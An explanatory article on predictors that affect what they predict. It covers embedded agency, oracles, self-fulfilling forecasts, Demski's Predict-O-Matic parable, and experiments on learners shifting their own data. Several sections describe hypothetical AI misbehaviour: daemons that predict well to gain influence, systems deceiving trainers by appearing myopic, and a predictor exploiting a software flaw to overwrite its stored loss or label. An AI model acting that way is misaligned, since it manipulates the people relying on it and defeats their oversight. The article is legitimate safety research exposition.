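# Predictors that affect what they predict: embedded agency, the Predict-O-Matic and daemons in oracles

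## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

A predictor is a person or system that states the outcome of an event, or its probability, in advance. Statistics textbooks usually assume that the forecast does not affect the event. This is true of eclipses but not of share prices or elections, because people read those forecasts and act on them. The assumption is even harder to maintain for an AI system that makes predictions. The system runs on hardware in the world it predicts, some of its questions may depend on its own later answers, and its training may have favoured certain answers for reasons its designers never considered.

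Such predictors are a topic in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory concerned with agents that are smaller than the world they reason about and made of the same material. Researchers study these predictors because a machine that only predicts looks like one of the safest forms a very capable AI could take, and they want to know whether it is.

### Agents outside and inside the world

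Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is the standard example of an agent that stands outside its world. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Because the agent does not know which environment it faces, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count far more than long ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over those programs. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, since a computer could approach its choices only in the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence.

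Hutter explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that AIXI extends an older scheme for passive prediction to agents that act. The passive scheme outperforms all other predictors in a strong mathematical sense. It assumes that predictions don't affect the sequence being predicted.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player. AIXI also considers only computable worlds, none of which could contain AIXI because it is uncomputable.

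Real agents cannot view their world from outside. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent embedded if it is a physical part of the environment it reasons about, with no fixed boundary between the two. Their example is Emmy, who lives in the environment she is trying to change, unlike Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant drew four research problems from these complications, which overlap a good deal.

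Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when its choice is itself part of the world and it isn't given a function from actions to outcomes. An agent that can work out what it will do has no obvious way to reason about what would happen if it did something else. The world may also contain copies of the agent or accurate predictors of it.

Embedded world-models is the problem of modelling a world that contains the modeller. The agent is too small to hold a full description of the world, so many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning no longer hold. The model is also part of the world, so changing the model can change the world it describes.

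Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build, or grow into, a more capable successor that keeps the original goals. The original agent has to trust reasoning it cannot follow in detail, and any measurable proxy it picks for its goals tends to stop matching them under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law).

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. If an agent searches a space that includes other agents, it may find one that has its own aims and good reason to appear to share the searcher's.

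A system that does nothing but predict inherits embedded world-models and subsystem alignment outright, since it is smaller than its world, sits inside it, and came out of a search. Robust delegation falls mainly on the people who rely on the system, for whom its accuracy score is the measurable stand-in. Decision theory looks like the problem that a predictor escapes, having no actions to choose between. But publishing a prediction is an action as soon as somebody responds to it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent will act as predicted, a powerful predictor can control the agent by choosing which prediction to tell it. (An agent determined to do the opposite of whatever it hears is immune: the predictor must either be wrong or keep quiet.)

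*Embedded Agency* surveys obstacles and offers no complete theory to remove them. Some later work has tried to rebuild AIXI as an agent that is part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as data to be explained by the same rules as its observations. They proved that when an adversary picks the actions, the resulting predictor can fail to learn an environment that merely repeats each action back to the agent. It is still unknown whether the agent's own choices would ever trigger this failure. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the agent beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so that it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its predictions converge on the truth when the true universe is among its hypotheses, a demanding condition that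 they satisfy for idealised agents.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers oracles because a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, those goals might be flawed, and solving that problem in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. Using an oracle safely seems to require less than a general solution, because its keepers can isolate it, read its answers and decide what to do, so any flaw in the system has to pass through a human decision before it does damage. In an Alignment Forum post about how oracles generalise from their training, Rubi and Johannes add that their limited domain may make them easier to align. They count generative models, including language models, as oracles.

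*Thinking inside the box* already acknowledged that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. A perfectly isolated oracle still gives answers, and a sufficiently skilled one might use them to persuade its keepers to release it. Most people think of this danger first, but the oracle needs no such skill in the stock-market example that Rubi and Johannes give. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall. Since either prediction would be correct, something else has to determine which one the oracle gives. Ideally it would give the one that is better for people, but ensuring this requires specifying good goals, which is the problem that using oracles was supposed to avoid.

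### Forecasts that move the event

A bank run is a simpler example. Suppose that a bank's depositors all follow one trusted forecaster, who announces a probability p that the bank will fail this month. The response function f(p) is the probability that the bank does fail once p is public. The response function is flat for an eclipse, because no announcement changes the chance of an eclipse.

For the bank, the chance of failure f(p) depends strongly on the announced forecast p. Suppose the bank is a little shaky. If the forecaster announces 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. An announcement of 40 per cent frightens enough of them to raise the chance to 70 per cent, which makes the forecast wrong. After an announcement of 95 per cent, nearly everyone tries to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure is 95 per cent. The forecasts of 10 and 95 per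 cent are fixed points, meaning that f(p) = p, so they are correct once announced. They are also called self-fulfilling predictions, after the "self-fulfilling prophecy" that the sociologist Robert K. Merton described in 1948. A forecaster who announced 95 per cent for a hundred such banks would have an excellent record, and nobody could tell from the record alone that most of those banks could have survived.

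If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the curve must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere. If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, knowing that the builders will look at the map and then build a different route, so no map can be accurate.

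Fixed points also upset the usual way of rewarding honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring probabilities under which honesty maximises the expected score, provided the report does not affect the event. The quadratic rule charges the forecaster (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Somebody who believes that the event has probability q therefore expects to lose

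q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster predicting an eclipse cannot affect the remaining term, q(1 − q), so the forecaster does best by being honest.

With the bank, q is f(p), so the forecaster can influence the remainder too. At a fixed point (p − q)² is zero and the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the announcement of 10 per cent and 0.0475 for the announcement of 95. The forecast that ruins the bank therefore has about half the expected loss of the other. The loss is lower when the outcome is closer to certain, whether that outcome is ruin or survival. If the bank were sounder and its calm fixed point lay at 1 per cent, the reassuring forecast would have the lower expected loss. Rubi and Johannes state the general worry that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world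 more predictable, and that some very predictable worlds are terrible.

### What training rewards

An incentive in a formula affects a machine-learning system only through training. Developers often train a predictor on a fixed set of past events whose outcomes were settled before it gave any answer, so its predictions can't have changed them and the response function plays no part. As Rubi and Johannes stress, this training doesn't determine how the system will behave later. Two predictors with identical records on old data can diverge once people start to read their answers, because one takes the effect of its own forecast into account while the other predicts what would have happened without it.

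Online training uses outcomes that occur after the system's predictions have been released. Any influence a prediction has on the outcome therefore affects the error used to correct the system. Depending on the algorithm, training may come to favour predictions that bring about easily predicted events.

Myopic training scores each answer only on its own error and ignores its effect on later questions. Without that restriction, a system could reduce its total error by giving a poor answer that made later questions easier. The restriction does not help with the bank, because the announcement and the failure it causes belong to the same question. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle quite likely has to be myopic to be safe, and that myopia may be nearly enough, depending on how dangerous it is to optimise for fixed points. They find it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic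 oracles by default, but they know of no way to make that outcome more likely.

Training is also a search through a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the winning program may itself contain a search. An inner optimiser is a part of a trained system that searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the training objective. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "mesa-optimizer" and give evolution as a natural example. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it produced humans, who make plans in pursuit of many other things. An inner optimiser still has to do well on the examples checked in training, or the search would have discarded it, so any difference in aims tends to show only when circumstances change.

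A daemon is an inner optimiser, or an agent-like hypothesis inside a predictor, that predicts well to gain influence for other ends. Demski and Garrabrant cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 article "Optimization Daemons" on the problem. A daemon can give the same answers as an honest predictor for as long as good answers keep it in place, so testing its accuracy is a poor way to detect it. Whether a search for good predictors would produce daemons is a separate question.

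### Three separate questions

People debating dangerous predictors often conflate three questions, and Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine, draws much of its plot from them. The first is whether the predictions affect events, which depends on the world and on who is listening. The second is whether the predictor represents that effect, which depends on its self-model. A self-model here is whatever the predictor represents about itself, even if it doesn't recognise that the system it is representing is itself. The third is whether anything selects for exploiting the effect, which depends on the training process and on any inner optimiser that process has produced.

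Whether a predictor affects what it predicts, whether it represents that effect, and whether it has been selected for that effect are largely separate questions. Suppose an agency fits a statistical model of bank failures to old data and then publishes it. The model influences depositors, although it doesn't represent its own publication and wasn't selected for causing runs. If the agency instead maintained fifty such models, published each one's forecasts for a different group of shaky banks, and kept the models with the lowest error every year, alarmist models might win because their forecasts can cause the failures they predict. This could happen even if none of the models represented a depositor reading the news. A model could also represent its readers in detail without having gained anything from doing so, if all its training data predate its first forecast. Any danger would then have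 to come from how the model generalises, or from a daemon, which would find it very useful to know that people act on the forecasts.

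## The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Abram Demski posted a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a machine that forecasts whatever its users ask about. Its makers train it only to be accurate. An intern, an engineer, a mathematician and an economist confidently disagree about what the machine will do once people rely on it. Demski himself was far from confident, and he used fiction partly because characters can state a view without the caveats he would have had to add. The story describes possible mechanisms but gives no evidence that any of them operates in a real system.

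Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, separates four dangers in the story and looks for historical cases. He offers cases for all but one, the danger of an unwanted agent inside the machine.

### The four dangers

The most familiar danger is that the machine's predictions are self-fulfilling, as the forecast of a bank failure was. In a reply to John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), which responded to the story, Demski wrote that much depends on whether the machine explicitly searches for fixed points. If it does, something has to choose among them, and the choice steers events even if it is random. If it doesn't, the machine may keep giving inconsistent answers forever or drift into a fixed point anyway.

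Demski illustrates the drift with a user who often asks the machine what he is going to do and tends to follow its predictions when he can. At first the machine predicts his behavior as it would anyone else's. Hearing the predictions makes his behavior a little more regular. The machine learns the new regularities, especially which predictions work well as suggestions, and his behavior becomes more regular still. Together they reach a fixed point, though neither is looking for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may predict something close to the fixed point straight away.

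Publishing a forecast can also keep it from coming true. Sempere's example is a forecast from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. It assumed no further intervention, and it helped bring about the international response that kept the number far lower.

A second danger is pressure towards a more predictable world. The quadratic rule gives a lower average loss when an outcome is closer to certain, so a machine that could turn open questions into settled ones would lower its loss without getting better at forecasting. The story uses George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, and describes it as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The score does not distinguish it from a reliable outcome that people would like.

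Sempere's historical parallel is the fixed surname. States imposed permanent family names, often against local resistance, so that officials could identify, tax and conscript people more easily. The parallel is imperfect because those officials set out to make the population more legible, whereas the machine's makers want only good forecasts. Sempere asked his readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable, so he evidently thought he had too few.

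Prediction markets create the opposite incentive. They sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as the event's probability. Suppose a contract on a company's collapse costs 5 cents. An executive who buys 10,000 of them for $500 and then ruins the company makes a profit of $9,500. If traders had expected the collapse and bid the price up to 95 cents, the same contracts would have cost $9,500 and the profit would have been only $500. The market therefore rewards people most for causing events that nobody expects. Sempere calls this a market for entropy. A character in the story mentions assassination and flooding the streets with jelly beans as ways to profit, and adds that this is basically why rules against insider trading are necessary.

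Traders have already acted on this incentive where the outcome is easy to influence. On 12 February 2026 the betting platform Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window above its opening price. Bitcoin Magazine reports on a study of these contracts by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu. A trader who held the contract could move the price that settled the bet by trading Bitcoin at the end of the window. According to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), this could mean buying on the exchange Binance in the final seconds. The practice moved money from ordinary bettors to a small group of manipulators. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), the study attributes the manipulation to the contract's design, because bettors can also trade the asset whose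 price settles the bet, an option with no equivalent in election betting.

Some bettors can influence other kinds of event. The exchange Kalshi forbids customers to trade on outcomes that they can influence directly or indirectly. *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* describes a candidate who traded on his own candidacy in 2025. Kalshi imposed a penalty of $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years. Insider trading doesn't require influence over the outcome. The trader in Schwartz (2026), *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro's downfall*, could have profited just by knowing in advance that American forces would capture the Venezuelan president. Such a bet makes the price more accurate, whereas the executive in the example makes the world worse so that a prediction comes true.

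It is less clear how this danger would arise in a single machine that nobody pays. The economist in the story compares the machine's learning algorithm to a prediction market. Training gives more influence to parts of the machine that were right where the rest was wrong, much as a market enriches traders who correctly bet against the price. A part that could arrange surprises and foresee them would therefore gain influence. But if the machine affects the world only through its published forecasts, its parts have to arrange surprises through those forecasts. An event the machine has openly forecast is no longer much of a surprise, and a forecast that conceals the event counts as an error.

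The fourth danger appears near the end of the story, which addresses a strategist inside the machine as "you". This strategist is a large cluster of connections that the learning algorithm keeps because it supplies useful information. It also bends some answers towards its own purposes. This makes those answers less accurate, but the strategist adds more accuracy than it takes away, so removing it would make the machine less accurate.

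The strategist's position seems precarious, though, because a cluster that supplied the same information without the distortions would score even better, and training should strengthen that cluster and weaken the strategist. Demski had made a similar, more general argument a few weeks before the story.

### Why ordinary training may not reward manipulation

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a predictor. Developers supply questions and their correct answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the system after each question to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each adjustable number in the system would raise or lower the loss, then changes the number in the direction that lowers it.

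Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, asks why a system trained in this way would change its beliefs to fit the world but not also change the world to fit its beliefs, since either would reduce the gap between them. He uses "partial agency" to mean optimising through some channels of influence while neglecting others. He had long assumed that any strong selection process would eventually produce full agents, which exploit every channel. *Partial Agency* suggests instead that learning produces partial agents by default, because of how it assigns credit.

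Suppose that a system can answer question i in a way that makes a later question j easier. The altered answer raises the loss on i by 0.1 and lowers the loss on j by 1.0, so the total loss falls by 0.9. Training still penalises the altered answer. When the algorithm processes question i, it weakens whatever produced that answer, because the answer raised the loss on i. By the time it processes question j, the answer to i has already been given, so it strengthens whatever took advantage of the easier question. That may be an entirely different set of connections from the one that produced the answer to i.

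Manipulation can survive if the same connections both manipulate i and answer j, since they then lose 0.1 and gain 1.0. Demski considers this fragile. Suppose twenty groups of connections can all give the easy answer to j, and they split the credit equally, at 0.05 each. The group that also manipulated i ends up 0.05 worse off, while the other nineteen end up 0.05 better off. (Real gradients don't divide so neatly.) Demski compares the nineteen to parasites. As they grow and the manipulating group weakens, that group loses control of the answer to i, and j becomes hard again. The system is then less accurate than it could have been, and Demski thinks this is exactly what people should want from a predictor.

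Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system on the rewards that its actions bring over time. It explicitly tracks how earlier actions contributed to later rewards, so it can credit the saving on j to the answer that caused it.

In the discussion under *Partial Agency*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the result comes from treating questions as independent draws from the same source. An algorithm that makes this assumption cannot represent how one question influences another. Demski replied that the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, which does not make this assumption. Solomonoff induction is the passive prediction scheme that AIXI extends. Like AIXI, it gives simpler hypotheses more weight at the start, then raises or lowers the weight of each one according to its accuracy.

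Suppose the leading hypothesis is a manipulator, which accepts an extra loss of 0.1 each round to make something else easy to predict. A rival hypothesis makes the same easy prediction without taking the extra loss. With a logarithmic loss, the rival's weight relative to the manipulator's grows by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, per round. Even if the rival starts with a millionth of the manipulator's weight, it catches up after about 138 rounds. The manipulator gets no credit for making the world easier to predict, because the scheme scores each hypothesis only on its predictions, regardless of how much influence it had at the time. Shah answered that he had meant independence only as an especially clean example.

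However, the argument depends on free riders, systems that gain from a sacrifice without making it. The agency that published fifty models' forecasts to fifty separate groups of banks had none, because only the model that caused a panic benefited from it. One commenter claimed that evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best members of a population, would tend to produce systems that sacrifice present accuracy for later gains. He withdrew the claim after Demski pointed out a mistake in his reasoning. When a population shares one set of questions, members that make no sacrifice also receive the gains. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether real learning algorithms behave as the credit argument implies.

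Evan Hubinger, whose notion of myopia Demski was developing, raised a different objection. Partial agency is odd to specify mathematically, and a full agent may be a simpler program. If training favours simple programs, it could produce full agents even though their wider agency gives them no advantage in training. Some of them might also behave myopically during training, because they discount the future or because they are deceiving their trainers. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but thought it applied to the start of training rather than its limit. If training penalises manipulators, they should eventually lose out, however common they are at first. But people may have to use the system before training reaches that limit.

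Demski later described myopia more formally, using weights. Let w(n, i) be the weight the system gives to the score on question i when it chooses answer n. In the strictest form of myopia, w(n, i) is 1 when i equals n and 0 otherwise. A system is not myopic if the weights depend only on i, because all its answers then serve a common goal. If all weights are equal, the altered answer in the example changes the loss by 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9, so it is worth giving. Under strict myopia, only the 0.1 increase counts, so the system answers question i honestly.

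But a strictly myopic system can still choose the forecast that ruins the shaky bank, because the benefit falls entirely within w(n, n). Later work often starts by assuming myopia. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), for instance, assumes that a predictor chooses each output to be the best possible prediction, not to make future predictions easier, and treats how likely we are to get such a model as a separate question.

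### Inner optimisers and tampering

Demski gave two caveats to the credit argument, which he did not offer as a reason to dismiss inner optimisers. If an inner optimiser emerges, the gradients may all feed through one coherent structure. Free riders would have difficulty exploiting that structure's strategy because they would have too little information about it. In the numerical example, the inner optimiser would both lose the 0.1 and gain most or all of the 1.0.

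His other caveat is that an inner optimiser might not manipulate anything during training. It could give myopic answers to every training question while having longer-term aims, or it could have myopic aims that are very different from accuracy. In either case, training would have no manipulation to penalise, so the credit argument would not apply. The discussion of daemons covers how such a system might arise.

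Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, objected that even a myopic system might tamper with how the current question is scored. Training could produce an inner optimiser whose objective is a low value in the memory location where the computer stores the loss, or a close match between its output and the stored label. Either objective would lead it to give good answers across a very diverse set of questions, since good answers are normally the easiest way to achieve a low loss. With a sufficiently detailed model of the world, though, it might find an output that triggers a flaw in the software reading it, take over the computer and overwrite the loss or the label, all without sacrificing one question for another.

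Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said he would be very surprised to see it. He expects inner optimisers to have objectives that are simple, fast to compute and easy to state in terms of their input. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which is simple in this sense, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, because they would need an elaborate model of the world to represent that desire. An objective about a particular memory location would also require such a model. He made an exception for systems that deliberately deceive their trainers, which he regarded as a separate problem.

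Dai replied that a simple objective would produce more errors than an objective about the stored loss if the training data were diverse enough. With enough data and computing power, training should therefore move towards the objective about the stored loss, although he granted that a deceptive system might appear first. Another commenter added that when a label is wrong, a system that aims at the stored label scores better than one that aims at the truth. He also described how, after training, a system that aims at accurate answers might learn that accuracy always coincides with the contents of a certain memory location and begin to aim at those contents instead.

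The disagreement depends on how much simplicity training will give up for small gains in accuracy, and neither Dai nor Hubinger had measurements to settle it. Demski agreed with Dai that myopia is not equivalent to fitting beliefs to the world, and that myopia may be the weaker condition. Myopia can stop a system from sacrificing one answer to improve another, but it may not ensure that the system fits its beliefs to the world rather than changing the world to fit its beliefs.

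### Fixed datasets and online training

Maxwell's post gave a different reason for optimism. He thought that a predictor would by default treat itself as one more object in the world, with no special knowledge of what it was about to predict, and so would not look for self-fulfilling answers. In the comments, the researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that training doesn't depend on how a predictor represents itself. If training produced a version that could reason about its own effect and find fixed points, that version's predictions would come true, and training would select it.

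Maxwell and Finnveden realized only after several exchanges that they were imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell meant training on a fixed dataset, which Finnveden agreed would not select for influence. Finnveden was thinking of online training, in which several answers to a question might count as correct because giving any one of them could make it true.

Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden agreed that it was closer, but pointed out that the developers might not notice. If it hadn't occurred to them that predictions affect events, they could believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

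Maxwell also argued that gradient descent doesn't play the future forward and add the feedback to the loss it minimises. The bank shows how far this is true. Let y be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, so that the quadratic loss is (p − y)². Gradient descent treats the outcome y as given and follows the slope 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)). The announcement p also affects the outcome, however, and the slope of the true expected loss is

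2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the chance of failure rises with the announcement. The additional term measures what the forecaster gains or loses by moving the outcome, and ordinary gradient descent leaves it out.

Without that term, training still pushes p towards f(p) and stops, on average, only at a fixed point. A forecaster that starts at 40 per cent, where the chance of failure is 70 per cent, will raise its forecast until it reaches 95, if there is no other fixed point on the way. A forecaster that starts at 10 per cent will stay there, although the loss at 95 is lower. Training by trial and error compares the losses that follow different announcements, so it includes the missing term and favours 95. Online training can thus select for fixed points even with ordinary gradients, as Finnveden expected, but Maxwell was right that such gradients don't specifically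 favour the one with the lowest loss.

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) states, without this condition, that a system that maximises predictive accuracy ends up choosing self-confirming predictions, which can be arbitrarily bad. That holds for a system that maximises its accuracy by every available means, including by influencing events. Training on a fixed dataset gives no particular reason to expect such a system, although it doesn't rule one out.

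The line between training on a fixed dataset and online training is also less clear in practice than in the argument. Maxwell allowed that a dataset might include a predictor's own past forecasts and their outcomes, and that the predictor might learn from these to make its predictions more self-fulfilling. If developers regularly retrain a published model on the latest outcomes, each dataset is fixed while they use it, but earlier forecasts have helped to shape it, so the repeated retraining is a slow form of online training.

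### Outcomes that are easily confused

Maxwell had offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain how his kind of predictor might go wrong. Demski replied that he wasn't sure what going wrong meant, because many different things could happen. The table gives his list, with examples mostly from the bank.

| Outcome | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The predictor becomes non-myopic and lowers its long-term loss at the expense of individual answers. | It gives a poor forecast for one bank because the resulting panic makes next month's questions easier. |
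| It chooses self-fulfilling predictions strategically, to lower its loss on the question at hand. | It announces 95 per cent because the expected loss is lower than at 10. |
| It tends to make self-fulfilling predictions, whether or not they lower its loss. | It settles at 10 or 95 per cent depending on where it started. |
| It makes self-fulfilling predictions that differ from the ones society has settled on. | It forecasts that money will lose its value, and people stop accepting money. |
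| It lowers its loss strategically by some means other than better answers. | It alters the record of which banks failed. |
| It manipulates the world strategically for any purpose. | It protects one bank with false reassurance, at a cost in accuracy. |
| It contributes to a catastrophe by any route. | It makes an honest mistake about a bank on which the whole economy depends. |

Demski added that a non-myopic predictor need not plan anything, since training might have favoured answers that happened to reduce its loss later. A non-myopic predictor also need not make self-fulfilling predictions. The answer that added 0.1 to the loss on question i was a worse answer, not a self-fulfilling one. A myopic predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions, as the forecaster does when it causes the bank to fail by announcing 95 per cent to minimise its loss on that one question.

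## Experiments on whether learners exploit their own influence

The argument from per-question credit implies that a learner trained on one answer at a time will not give up accuracy now to make later questions easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using learners small enough to understand completely. They asked whether a learner would make its future inputs easier if it could, even though its designers want it to treat each step separately.

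Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's behaviour causes in its own data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, uses the newer name "performative drift". Such a shift can be welcome, for example when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so fewer of the predicted collisions happen. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making its readers more predictable, which is less welcome.

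A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm could expose a hidden incentive, even if the way the learner is scored stayed the same.

### Two small tests

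One test is a supervised task with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for both is therefore zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an expected loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first. It does better in the long run, but raising the prediction at any single step adds 0.25 to that step's loss and reduces the loss only at the next step.

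The other test is a reinforcement-learning task based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

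Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The designers want an agent that considers only the current reward, because such an agent has no reason to change its future data. An agent passes the test by defecting, and cooperation counts as failure even though it earns more on average.

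With ordinary learning algorithms, the learners almost always passed both tests, as the credit argument implies. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its loss or reward at the last step of the interval.

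Learners often failed both tests when populations were large and intervals were short. The prisoner's dilemma runs used populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. Krueger and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated these runs.

### Why selection among learners makes a difference

In the number-prediction test, gradient descent always pushes the second prediction back towards zero, but the outer loop compares learners whose current data already reflect their earlier behaviour. At the end of an interval, a learner that has been predicting just over 0.5 has an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 2 for an honest one, so the outer loop copies the learner with the lower loss. That learner may have started with a high prediction by chance. A large population contains more such outliers, and a short interval gives gradient descent less time to correct them before the next selection.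 Selection among the fifty models of bank failures worked the same way.

The outer loop also favoured cooperation when T was 1, even though it then looked no further ahead than the learners did. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was responding to a correlation between cooperation and reward. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it is receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation.

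In one example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it plays against its own earlier defection. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 and rank below the cooperators, so defection doesn't take over.

Two control experiments separated this correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon. In the first, an outer loop adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer horizon was enough to produce it.

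The second control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But in a streak of defections, nearly every defection follows another and earns −1/2, while in a streak of cooperation, nearly every cooperative action earns 0. The two averages can therefore end up almost equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07, and the pattern persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

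That result depended on contrived starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues set the first state to cooperation and gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

None of these learners could plan. In the main version of the prisoner's dilemma test, the whole agent is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The tests show that selection can produce learners that exploit their influence without representing it, but they give no evidence about whether a large predictor would work out its own influence and plan how to use it.

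### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If one learner sacrifices accuracy to make the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit and ranks higher in the next selection. This creates the free riders that the credit argument depends on. Context swapping needs more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection, and the copies must not affect one another.

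Context swapping brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where cooperation was still as high as 20 per cent. With context swapping, no run had Q-learning agents that cooperated most of the time.

The remedy didn't work in the third experiment, a deliberately crude simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will click and puts it at the top. Users become more loyal to the service in proportion to their interest in the top article, and loyal types visit more often. Users also become more interested in that type of article, while their other interests shrink. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by attracting predictable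 users or by narrowing users' interests.

Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using the same random seeds. Each run had 20 recommenders, and population-based training selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. One type of user typically took over the platform within a few hundred steps.

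Some shift was inevitable because the simulation always makes users more interested in what they see. A more accurate recommender might also cause more shift without any selection for influence, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more shift than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy, and with less shift below it. These results held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

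Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training. Without population-based training, context swapping mainly hampered learning. The users in different copies of the environment grew different, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the recommender experiment with 100 seeds and found a further problem. Context swapping at first reduced the drift in users' interests, because it slowed learning. Later, the variety of environments made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show users the same topics more often, so the drift ended up larger. (Even random recommendations caused some.)

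Their alternative changes the outer loop's score to an estimate of how well each recommender would have done if it had not changed its users' interests. The simplest estimate keeps those interests at their starting values. A second lets them develop as they would under random recommendations, and a third uses a simple rule for how they normally change. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

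Some drift remained because the method removes only the reward for causing it. The method also needs an estimate of how users would have developed under different recommendations. A simulation can provide that estimate, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that for real users, experiments alone generally can't determine it beyond a single step.

### Language models that can make a later task easier

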